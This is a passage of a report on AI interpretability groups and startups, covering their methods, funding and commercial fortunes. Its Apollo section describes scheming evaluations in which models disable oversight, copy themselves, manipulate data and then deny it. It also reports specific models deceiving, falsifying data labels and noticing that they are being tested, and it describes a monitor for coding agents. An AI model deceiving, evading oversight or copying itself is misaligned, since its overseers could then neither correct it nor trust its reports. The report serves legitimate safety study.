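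Their new version, VPD, differs from SPD mainly in how it chooses the multipliers. SPD picks them at random, which seldom tests the worst cases. For example, suppose ten pieces judged unimportant can stand in for one another, so that the output suffers only when all ten are nearly gone. The chance that ten random multipliers all fall below 0.1 is one in ten billion. VPD instead searches for the multipliers that damage the output most and trains the pieces to withstand them. The V comes from "adversarial", because APD was already the abbreviation for the first version.

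The decomposition also covers attention layers, which move information between tokens through several parallel units called heads. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using sparse features, have had trouble with these layers. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces typically span several heads. Two of these pieces together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be" or a similar verb. The researchers also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and changed its predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

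Compared with transcoders, the pieces were about as easy to interpret, showed less feature splitting, and gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy under standard training objectives. In a May 2026 post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about", which is a forecast. Researchers also started applying SAEs to a model of about this size and soon moved to commercial ones, but the later decline in SAEs' reputation suggests that reaching a large model is not the hardest part.

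### Probes for deception

Some of the interpretability team worked on toy models, while others worked on detecting deception, the problem Apollo was founded to solve. They tested several existing techniques, including simple probes, on language models acting as agents that carry out tasks over many steps. They particularly wanted to know whether probes would still work in these realistic settings.

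In December 2024, Apollo Research reported, based on preliminary results, that probes could serve as one layer in a "defense in depth", meaning several imperfect safeguards that back each other up, but were "not reliable enough on their own". This project came closest to joining the two halves of the original plan. Its early results supported a modest version of that plan, in which interpretability could supplement behavioral tests but not replace them.

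### How the team ended

At the end of 2024, Apollo still wanted its interpretability team to grow. It argued that most research in the field followed directions chosen by the leading AI companies, and that an organization independent of them should develop and criticize methods. It said it wanted to become that organization and was looking for a large funder. A philanthropic donor had commissioned Apollo to design a program to support the field, which is why Sharkey organized the review of open problems published in January 2025.

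The team left in the first half of 2025. The APD paper came from Apollo. Sharkey posted it online on January 25, and the SPD paper followed on June 27, according to the dates on the author page *Lee Sharkey*. By then, all three SPD authors were at Goodfire, though a footnote says that Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work at Apollo.

Sharkey explained the move on The Cognitive Revolution later that year. Apollo's leadership had decided it was probably better to "double down on the evals side of things", which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". Sharkey, who remained somewhat involved with Apollo, said everyone had agreed with the decision. Goodfire was a natural place to continue because Sharkey knew its founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, and had introduced them to each other before they started the company. Labenz suggested that Goodfire's access to private capital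 would help the research scale. Sharkey agreed, but did not give this as the reason for leaving Apollo.

Stefan Heimersheim, a lead contributor to the APD paper who had also worked on detecting deception, joined FAR.AI in 2025 instead of going to Goodfire. FAR.AI announced the hire in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Heimersheim left in February 2026 and now works at Google DeepMind, according to the profile *Stefan Heimersheim*.

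### Evaluations, a new legal form and Watcher

Meanwhile, AI companies had made Apollo's evaluations part of how they release models. The evaluations usually test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a typical test, a model works on a task, learns that its goal conflicts with what its developers want, and has an opportunity to disable oversight, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data. The testers record what the model does and whether it later denies having done it.

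Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists assessments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In August 2024, Apollo judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. By December, it had found that OpenAI's o1 could scheme in simple ways and sometimes did. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied.

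In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It gave three reasons: demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, the work had to become much larger, and Apollo expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to shape it. The investment firm 50Y led a seed round to pay for product development. Philanthropy would continue to fund governance work and some research.

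The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo took the third seat. The board had three seats at the time, so he could not outvote the other directors.

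Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents, which may leak passwords or go beyond what their users asked for. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Watcher Live blocks unwanted actions as they happen or steers the agent back to its task, while Watcher Analyze lets a company examine past failures. A separate group researches new monitors, including ones for scheming. Interpretability would be difficult to build into such a product when the agents run on closed models.

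### Did evaluations win because they had users?

Evaluations may have displaced interpretability at Apollo because they had users sooner. The timing fits this explanation. By the end of 2024, Apollo had tested three sets of OpenAI models and was earning money from contracts with customers such as governments and AI companies, while its interpretability team had encouraging results on toy models and a deception detector that was not yet reliable. When Apollo later explained why it became a company, it also started with market demand.

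However, "displaced" suggests that interpretability and evaluations were more equal at Apollo than they were. Apollo introduced itself in 2023 as an "AI evals research organization", and Apollo Research (2024) used nearly the same description a year later. Interpretability was supposed to improve evaluations, so when it was slow to do so, concentrating on evaluations was consistent with the original purpose. Sharkey does not mention users in his account.

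Money may have mattered as much. In December 2024, Apollo Research said its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising and still lacked long-term philanthropic commitments of at least $1 million a year. An interpretability team with no product depended more on such donors than an evaluations team with paying customers. Goodfire, by contrast, had raised $50 million by the time Sharkey described the move, from investors who funded interpretability before it had many users and expected to profit from it later.

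The original argument for interpretability has meanwhile become stronger. When Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrote that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

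Apollo is responding mainly by studying how scheming arises during training and by seeking deeper access to AI companies, including through a pilot in which its staff work inside OpenAI. In its May 2026 update, Apollo made evaluations the second priority of its scheming research, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

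## Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research: small groups built on one theory or one tool

Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research are small, grant-funded groups that started in 2023 and 2024. Timaeus and Simplex each depend on one theory about neural networks, and Decode Research depends mostly on one website. They have much less to fall back on than Apollo, which still had its evaluations when it gave up interpretability.

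### Timaeus

Timaeus is a nonprofit that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Jesse Hoogland, a MATS alumnus, founded it with Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. Its Hugging Face profile gives the founding date as October 2023. The founders took their research agenda from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to become the group's director of research, according to his MATS profile.

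The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors such as Jaan Tallinn on grants, has recommended about $1.9 million for Timaeus since 2023. About $522,000 of this appears to be matching money. The first two grants went through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, and those since 2025 have gone to the group's own corporation, Timaeus Research, Inc. In January 2026, Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London and was hiring remote contractors at $50 to $100 an hour.

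### The local learning coefficient

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, the measure of its errors. Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, studies the shape of the loss around low-loss settings of the weights. Often some weights can change together without affecting the loss. The more freedom the weights have to change in this way, the simpler the solution, because their values don't have to be specified as precisely.

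The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom. Take weights at which the loss is at a local minimum, let the loss rise by up to a small amount ε, and call the volume of nearby settings within that limit *V*(ε). The LLC, written λ, describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε does. For small ε, according to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025),

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(*m*−1)

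where *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number. In the simplest cases *m* is 1 and the last factor disappears.

If a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the loss stays below ε while *w* is between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2√ε, or 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the interval ten times shorter. The loss *w*⁴ is flatter at the bottom, and its interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. The same change in ε then shortens the interval only about threefold.

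With two weights and the loss *a*² + *b*², the region is a disc of area πε and the LLC is 1. For ordinary statistical models, the LLC is always half the number of parameters, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes. Neural networks are different because many of their weights are redundant. If the loss is (*a* + *b*)², for example, only the sum of the two weights matters, so the region is a strip along the line *a* = −*b*. The strip's area shrinks in proportion to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2, the same as for an ordinary model with one weight.

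Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the trained weights *w*\*, a random process wanders nearby while favoring low loss. The estimate given in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) is

λ̂ = *n*β · (average loss nearby − loss at *w*\*)

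where *n* is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the process favors low loss. For the loss *w*², the sampled weights follow a bell curve on which the loss averages 1/(2*n*β), so the formula gives 1/2, as it should.

### Stages of training

The LLC may help explain why networks learn some things abruptly. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) cites a formula by Watanabe that gives a solution with loss *L* a score of roughly *nL* + λ log *n*. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the network's parameters by how well it explains the data, favors the solution with the lowest score.

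Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, while a better one has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 20. After 100 examples, the crude solution scores about 33 and the better one about 97, so the learner favors the crude one because its score is lower. After 10,000 examples, the scores are about 1,046 and 684, and the learner has switched to the better one.

Real training follows a different procedure from this ideal learner's, but the founders of Timaeus expected it to contain similar switches, called phase transitions, in which new structure appears. After its first four months, Timaeus said it had been unclear how common these transitions were or whether anyone could detect them.

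Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues looked for stages in the training of a small two-layer language model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They estimated the model's local learning coefficient (LLC) at many points during training. The loss fell fairly smoothly, but the LLC curve leveled off or turned several times, and they treated those points as boundaries between stages. They then used separate tests to find out what the model had learned in each stage.

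In the first stage, the model learned which tokens commonly follow one another, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. In the third and fourth, it formed induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Induction heads let a model complete an unusual name after seeing it once in a text.

The LLC showed only when these changes happened. To identify them, the researchers used tests for mechanisms that earlier interpretability work had described. Still, a measure that shows when something has changed, without anybody knowing what to look for, could be useful for behavior that nobody has thought to test. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* narrowed the search further by varying the weights of one attention head at a time, which gives each head its own LLC.

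### Can the LLC scale?

It is unclear how well this would work on the largest models. The sampling takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. As *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* explains, the samples have to cover the region around the minimum without straying into neighboring minima. The LLC is also defined at a minimum, and a model halfway through training is usually not at one.

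Researchers have responded so far by checking the estimates in cases where theory gives the right answer. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* found them accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, but these networks lack the nonlinear operations that make real networks powerful. In July 2025, Hitchcock and Hoogland published a benchmark for the sampling methods, which Timaeus lists on its news page.

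Critics also question how much the theory explains. One gave Murfet the example of a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials, and doubted that the theory, though it applies, was enough to explain which functions the machine would learn. Murfet replied that many parameter settings encode each of these functions and that, without more thought, it was unclear how their LLCs compared. If a prediction takes this much work for 15 parameters, it is hard to see how anyone could derive one for a language model, and researchers will have to keep measuring instead.

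In one hiring post, Timaeus said the safety uses it hoped for included measuring how easily someone could reverse a model's safety training, measuring how susceptible a model is to prompts that get around its safeguards, and detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that particular inputs trigger. Identifying when induction heads appear during training is still far from any of these uses.

### Simplex

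Simplex applies computational mechanics, a branch of physics about predicting random processes, to neural networks. Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist and MATS scholar, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded it in 2024. That year they sought funding on Manifund to hire four researchers, saying progress was limited by "just being two people". By early 2026, Simplex was recruiting in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

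Simplex's main backer appears to be the Astera Institute, a science nonprofit that calls Simplex its largest AI safety effort on its *AI Safety* page. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of $74,000 in 2024 and $647,000 in 2026. Both went through Epistea, a Czech association, which suggests that Simplex uses it as a fiscal sponsor. Earlier supporters included FAR.AI's shared office in Berkeley, according to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025).

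### How an ideal predictor updates its beliefs

Simplex starts by asking what a network has to keep track of to predict its data as well as possible. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who knows this rule but not the current position in the cycle starts by giving each of the three positions a probability of 1/3.

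Suppose the observer sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1, or it could be the random digit, which comes out as 1 only half of the time. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely. The observer now believes with probability 2/3 that the random digit is next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 is next. Each further digit changes these beliefs again:

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
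|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The general rule for updating a belief η after seeing a token *x* is

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing *x*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, sums the new entries, and dividing by that sum makes them add up to 1 again.

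In three rows of the table, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer's beliefs differ. After 1, 0, 1, the observer knows that the digit after next will be 0, which the observer doesn't know at the start. An ideal predictor therefore has to remember more than its prediction for the next token, and Simplex expects a well-trained language model to do the same.

### A fractal in the activations

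Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one possibility. A process called Mess3 has three hidden states and produces the tokens A, B and C. The possible beliefs about its current state form a fractal of triangles within triangles. The researchers could calculate this fractal before looking inside any network, so it was a demanding prediction to test.

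Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. They recorded its activations, 64 numbers per token at the layer they examined, and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional plane that best matched the correct beliefs. The activations formed the predicted fractal on this plane.

A regression on 64 dimensions might produce almost any shape, so the researchers also fitted one from the activations to shuffled beliefs. The fractal then collapsed to a point in the middle. With the unshuffled beliefs, it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%, and it emerged gradually over training.

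The Mess3 experiment could not show whether the transformer represented more than it needed to predict the next token, because Mess3's next-token predictions preserve the geometry of the beliefs. The researchers therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

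### From toy processes to language models

The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that for natural language, a full list of beliefs would need more dimensions than a transformer has, and that nobody could calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the activations. Simplex had also warned in its Manifund appeal that the theory is most naturally about optimal prediction, and real models are not optimal predictors.

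Simplex's *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) addresses the problem of size. A world with ten independent parts, each with three possible states, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. A single belief about the whole world needs a probability for each combination, while separate beliefs about the ten parts need only 30 probabilities in total. Simplex reports that transformers trained on data with such parts store these beliefs separately, in directions at right angles to one another. How much this reduces the number of probabilities needed for real text depends on how close its parts are to being independent.

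The most recent extension uses language models that other organizations trained. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with up to about nine billion parameters on 40 artificial processes. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", without explaining the rule behind it. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off.

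Balcells and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, the probes recovered the correct beliefs with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. The researchers then changed the activations to represent a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this generally moved the models' predictions to those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

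The high *R*² values probably overstate the result. A probe could also recover beliefs surprisingly well from the activations for sequences with only short-range patterns or no pattern at all. The real processes had a smaller advantage than those values suggest, although it tended to be largest where the theory predicted. The researchers also chose processes that language models predict well. They could not establish whether the models use the information about beliefs that goes beyond the next token.

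So the theory now works on full-sized language models, but with artificial data, and the evidence from ordinary text is thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the features of Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes. Of 13 promising groups of features, five passed a test of whether position within the shape helped with prediction, and only one of those also had support from steering. The author considers this preliminary, mainly because no dataset of natural text has known correct hidden states. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Simplex has found how language models represent the world or how they handle a particular kind of puzzle.

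### Decode Research and Neuronpedia

Decode Research maintains tools that other interpretability researchers use. The best known is Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing and testing features. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, began working on it full time in 2023 and co-founded Decode Research, which was receiving grants under that name by 2024. It operates under Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that Timaeus once used, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025).

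Neuronpedia first built a role-playing game, with leaderboards and an item shop, in which members of the public described what a neuron responded to and a language model scored their answers. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. But the game was useful for only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Neuronpedia closed it and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), at the urging of Joseph Bloom, another MATS participant.

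A researcher who wants to know what an SAE feature means has to run the model on a lot of text and collect the passages that activate the feature. The website Neuronpedia does this once and publishes a page for each feature, called a dashboard, with example texts and usually an explanation written by a language model. Visitors can also steer some models on the site without a powerful computer.

Lin reported on Manifund that the first upload, of Bloom's SAEs for the small model GPT-2, produced about 295,000 dashboards. Later in 2024, the team planned to generate 40 million for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Decode Research also maintains SAELens, a software library for SAEs. It releases its code and data under a license that lets anyone reuse them.

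Most users are researchers, some of whom upload their own SAEs for others to inspect. It is funded by donors, who have included the Long-Term Future Fund and several people on Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $133,000 in 2024. The team is tiny, and in 2024 it consisted of Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges. Tigges, who had the main research background, later left, and a funder wrote in Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects* that David Chanin's involvement would help fill the gap.

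It is unclear whether anyone uses Neuronpedia to make decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if it is dangerous, and millions of labeled features do not show that. The labels are also a language model's guesses, based on the texts that most activate each feature. Supporters defend the site mainly as infrastructure. If it saves hundreds of researchers from building the same dashboards, it can be worth its small budget even if no developer ever consults it. That is reasonable, but it means Neuronpedia's value depends on the value of the research it supports.

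Neuronpedia was built around SAEs but has avoided declining with them by adding other methods. By 2026 it offered a tool for tracing how features influence one another, and "natural language autoencoders", which describe activations in words. The models it shared on Hugging Face that year included versions for Llama 3.3, which has about 70 billion parameters. Timaeus and Simplex are each built on one theory, so a similar change would be harder for them.

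### The National Deep Inference Fabric

A dashboard contains only what its makers decided to compute, so a researcher with a new question about a large model still has to run the model and see its activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers examine the models remotely for free. The project is based at Northeastern University in Boston and led by the computer scientist David Bau. The computers belong to the University of Illinois, according to NDIF.

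The US National Science Foundation is funding NDIF with a $9 million grant, announced in Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. That is more than three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research combined. The money arrives in installments. HigherGov, a site that tracks government awards, lists commitments of $1.6 million at the start and $6.2 million after later additions.

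NDIF removes the need for expensive hardware but does not give access to closed models. Methods developed on open models may carry over to similar closed ones, but only someone with access to the closed models can test this.

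## Leap Labs, Guide Labs and other small interpretability startups

Donors funded Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research, which could therefore give their work away, but several companies from the same years had to find something to sell. Leap Labs and Guide Labs were founded in 2023 and Tilde Research in 2024. Martian released its first product in March 2023. Resect AI launched later, in September 2026.

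### Leap Labs and the case for audits

Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs with Jugal Patel. According to Leap Labs, she was building AI systems for pathology in 2019 when she began to wonder what they had learned from their data. She later became known for her work on glitch tokens, strings of text that make a language model behave erratically.

In its launch post, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would provide a model, ideally with its training data, and get a readable account of what the model had learned. The company expected governments and businesses to start regulating and auditing powerful models, if only to prevent bias, and it wanted those audits to use its methods. It hoped to eventually put an interpretability system into the development process of every leading AI lab. Leap was a for-profit company looking for investors, and it argued that fast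 growth would also create jobs for alignment researchers.

Leap wanted methods that assume little about a model's design, because an auditor sees many kinds of models. One of its early methods generated inputs. For an image classifier, it starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's score for one class, such as "skin cancer". The resulting picture shows features the model uses to recognize that class, though a person still has to interpret it. If the picture contains a ruler, the model has probably learned to associate rulers with skin cancer, because doctors photograph suspicious moles next to them. The method can reveal this flaw when a test set misses it, since the test photographs may contain the same rulers.

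Open Philanthropy gave Leap $230,000 for research on model-agnostic methods. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* puts Leap's total funding at $3 million, but this figure is uncertain because Extruct AI is a data aggregator.

### Leap's turn to science

Leap's launch post called AI for scientific progress "an important side quest", but it later became the company's main business. Leap's product, described in *The Discovery Engine*, trains a neural network on a scientific dataset and then uses interpretability to extract the patterns the network learned. For example, a network trained on crop yields might learn that a fertilizer helps only in wet soil. The customer wants that finding and may have no further use for the network.

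Leap Labs claims that the system is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis, needs only hundreds of samples, and is free of bias and assumptions. The last claim is too strong, since a network can pick up a correlation that isn't causal. Leap Labs itself advises researchers to repeat an analysis with different data subsets and models, and to try it first on synthetic data where they know the right answer.

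Leap chose agriculture and materials science as its first markets. Its startup profile for The AI Conference mentions Bayer as an example of a company that works on both crops and drugs, not as a customer. Leap had 11 collaborations at the time and was still negotiating its first pilot with an industrial company. Speedinvest's *Leap Labs*, an investor's profile, lists a staff of one to ten and describes the business as data exploration tools for scientists, with audits no longer part of the description.

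### Guide Labs: a model with named concepts

Guide Labs wanted to build models that are interpretable from the start. It presented the idea in March 2024 as a member of the startup program Y Combinator (Guide Labs, 2024), and that November it announced a $9.3 million seed round led by Initialized Capital. Like Leap, Guide Labs cited governments' plans to regulate AI as a reason to expect demand. It imagined a doctor checking why a model had made a diagnosis, and a loan officer checking whether a model had relied on an applicant's race.

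Guide Labs argues that explaining a finished model is unreliable because training can produce many equally accurate models that work differently inside. An explanation of one model may not hold for another. The company therefore fixes the list of concepts before training and forces the model to use it. This puts Guide Labs at a commercial disadvantage because customers have to switch to its model, whereas Leap Labs offered to explain whatever model a customer already had.

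That model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) and the later technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describe how it ties its output to concepts:

1. Before training, software labels each chunk of the training text with concepts from a list of about 33,000. They cover both subject matter and tone, such as "analytical".
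2. The network reads text with some tokens hidden and computes activations for each hidden token, as an ordinary language model would.
3. A concept module rewrites these activations as a sum of three parts: the strongest 32 of the known concepts, the strongest 128 of about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model develops without labels, and a residual for whatever remains.
4. The model computes the score of every possible token from this sum by a linear operation, so each score is also a sum:

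score = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Training penalizes wrong tokens, concept predictions that disagree with the labels, inaccurate rewriting of the activations, and overlap between known and discovered concepts.

Suppose the model is predicting the word after "the Golden". "Gate" might get 3 points from a concept for landmarks, 0.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual, for a total of 4. "Retriever" might get 2.5, mostly from a concept for pets. Removing the landmark concept's contribution would lower "Gate" to 1, and the model would write "Retriever".

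This breakdown is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder added to a finished model only approximates the model's activations. However, the breakdown covers only the last step. It shows that the landmark concept favored "Gate", but not why the network activated that concept. That depends on the earlier layers, which are as opaque as those in other models.

### How much the names explain

Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts rather than the residual. That figure includes discovered concepts, which people have to label afterwards, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Leaving out the discovered concepts would probably make the model less capable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out that models lose capability when they pass everything through a fixed set of concepts, because those concepts rarely contain all the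 information a task requires.

A concept's name may also not describe what the concept does. In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Concepts contribute directly to every score, which partly answers this objection, but the model could still use a concept called "wildlife" to carry other information. Guide Labs found that the model can detect known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it about 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the "wildlife" concept responds to wildlife, but the concept could still respond to other things as well.

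### Accuracy and control

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling with open models of similar size. The reported averages cover seven benchmarks for base models and six for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the two sets of averages are not comparable.

| Model | Base model, average % | Instruction-tuned model, average % |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
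| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs concludes that interpretability did not reduce capability, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That may be right, but the table can't establish it, since the models were also trained on different data. The base model's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from one benchmark of school mathematics, on which Steerling scored 44.4% and the other two scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Without that benchmark, Steerling falls slightly behind both. Steerling had scored only 14% on it before an extra stage of training meant to fix such gaps.

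A buyer might accept lower accuracy in exchange for being able to correct the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on medical triage. Steerling caught 51 of the 144 hazardous cases in a set of 400 patient cases and messages. The researchers then chose the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and set them to various strengths. On the 200 cases written by a physician, the best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and made the model miss 29, not significantly different from the best setting. Oddly, the best setting also turned the hazard concepts off, so their meaning probably had little to do with the result.

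The same study tried methods designed for already trained models on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary open model. Steering with a sparse autoencoder changed nothing. Adding a direction computed from the model's own right and wrong answers corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of 65 correct detections.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Steerling. When the study appeared in March 2026, Guide Labs had released only the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model had been. Basu and colleagues also describe Steerling's concepts as medical, but Guide Labs describes a general list, which may contain few concepts suited to triage. Still, triage is close to the use Guide Labs had advertised to doctors, and turning named concepts up or down did not make the model's errors correctable.

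### What Guide Labs has released

Guide Labs says it published Steerling's weights in February 2026, with code to run the model but not to train it. In June it opened Clarity, a chat service based on an instruction-tuned version of the model, to invited users. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, show how a user can click on a passage to see its concepts and amplify or suppress any of them. They asked for a description of a computer scientist and got a very male one. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made it gender-neutral, which they said should give more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. One gender-neutral description is weak evidence for that, since a model can avoid "he" and still rank women lower.

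Clarity also shows the training passages most similar to a passage of output. The model may have learned from these passages, but their similarity doesn't prove that they influenced the answer.

Plant and Guo name no customers and invite companies to become partners. There is more evidence of outside use for the free model than for the service. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running the model on a desktop machine out of curiosity, and Basu and colleagues used it for research, but neither use was a sale. Built In's *Guide Labs* lists seven employees. The company was still active in late October 2026, when it published a post on running its models, according to Guide Labs' *Our Blog*.

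### Martian and Tilde Research

Martian sells a router, which sends each query to the language model most likely to answer it well at a low price. Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, two University of Pennsylvania graduates, founded the company. It had five people when it announced a $9 million seed round in November 2023, The Information reported. In its press release, carried in AIwire's *Martian Raises $9M for Advanced Model Mapping to Enhance LLM Performance* (2023), Martian called the router "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability".

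Martian's router has to predict how a model will do on a query without running it, and understanding the model makes that easier. But a competitor could build a router by recording which models do well on which queries. Customers who want lower bills have no reason to care which method Martian uses, so sales of the router are weak evidence of demand for interpretability. The founders told Cerebral Valley that their mission was to build a more interpretable alternative to the transformer. Martian has continued to do interpretability research while also working on tools for measuring how models behave.

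Tilde Research moved further from interpretability, which was central to the company when it started and is now, at most, one of several ways it tries to build better models. Simplify's job-site profile, *Tilde Research*, describes tools for understanding and controlling models in use. An early job advertisement, Tilde Research's *ML Researcher*, gives the company's mission as building "applied interpretability solutions". By February 2026, Tilde Research's *ML Researcher (Internship and Full-time)* listed interpretability alongside new architectures and the science of pretraining. Fast AI Jobs' *Tilde jobs, careers, and hiring context* now describes an infrastructure company that makes training cheaper and has $8 million in seed funding.

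### Resect AI

Resect AI launched on September 3, 2026 with $25 million, more than two and a half times what Guide Labs raised in its seed round. Its technology is meant to stop hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. Most monitoring tools check the finished text, but Resect says it reads and changes a model's internal state while the model is answering, before the false statement appears, according to GeekWire. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) describes the intended product as an accountability layer for businesses.

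The launch shows that investors still saw a market for interpretability three years after Leap's founding. It is weaker evidence of demand from customers, because the money came from private equity investors and both the open-source technology and the business products were still "forthcoming", according to Pulse 2.0's *Resect AI Launches Out Of Stealth With $25 Million In Funding*. Resect is also offering customers fewer errors, which they can value without reading an explanation.

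### Did anyone pay for explanations?

Leap was partly right about regulation. Basu and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration under which clinicians should be able to recognize a model's errors. But as they describe them, neither obliges a developer to buy a tool for examining a model's internals, and a developer can try to comply through documentation, testing and monitoring of outputs.

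There is little public evidence that these companies found buyers for explanations of AI models. Leap turned to scientific data, Martian marketed its product as a way to save money, and Tilde moved toward making training cheaper. Even Goodfire, which raised far more, used its work with a scientific collaborator, the Arc Institute, to illustrate the value of its tools when it announced its Series A. In science, the explanation can itself be the discovery, so it doesn't have to compete with cheaper ways of checking the model.

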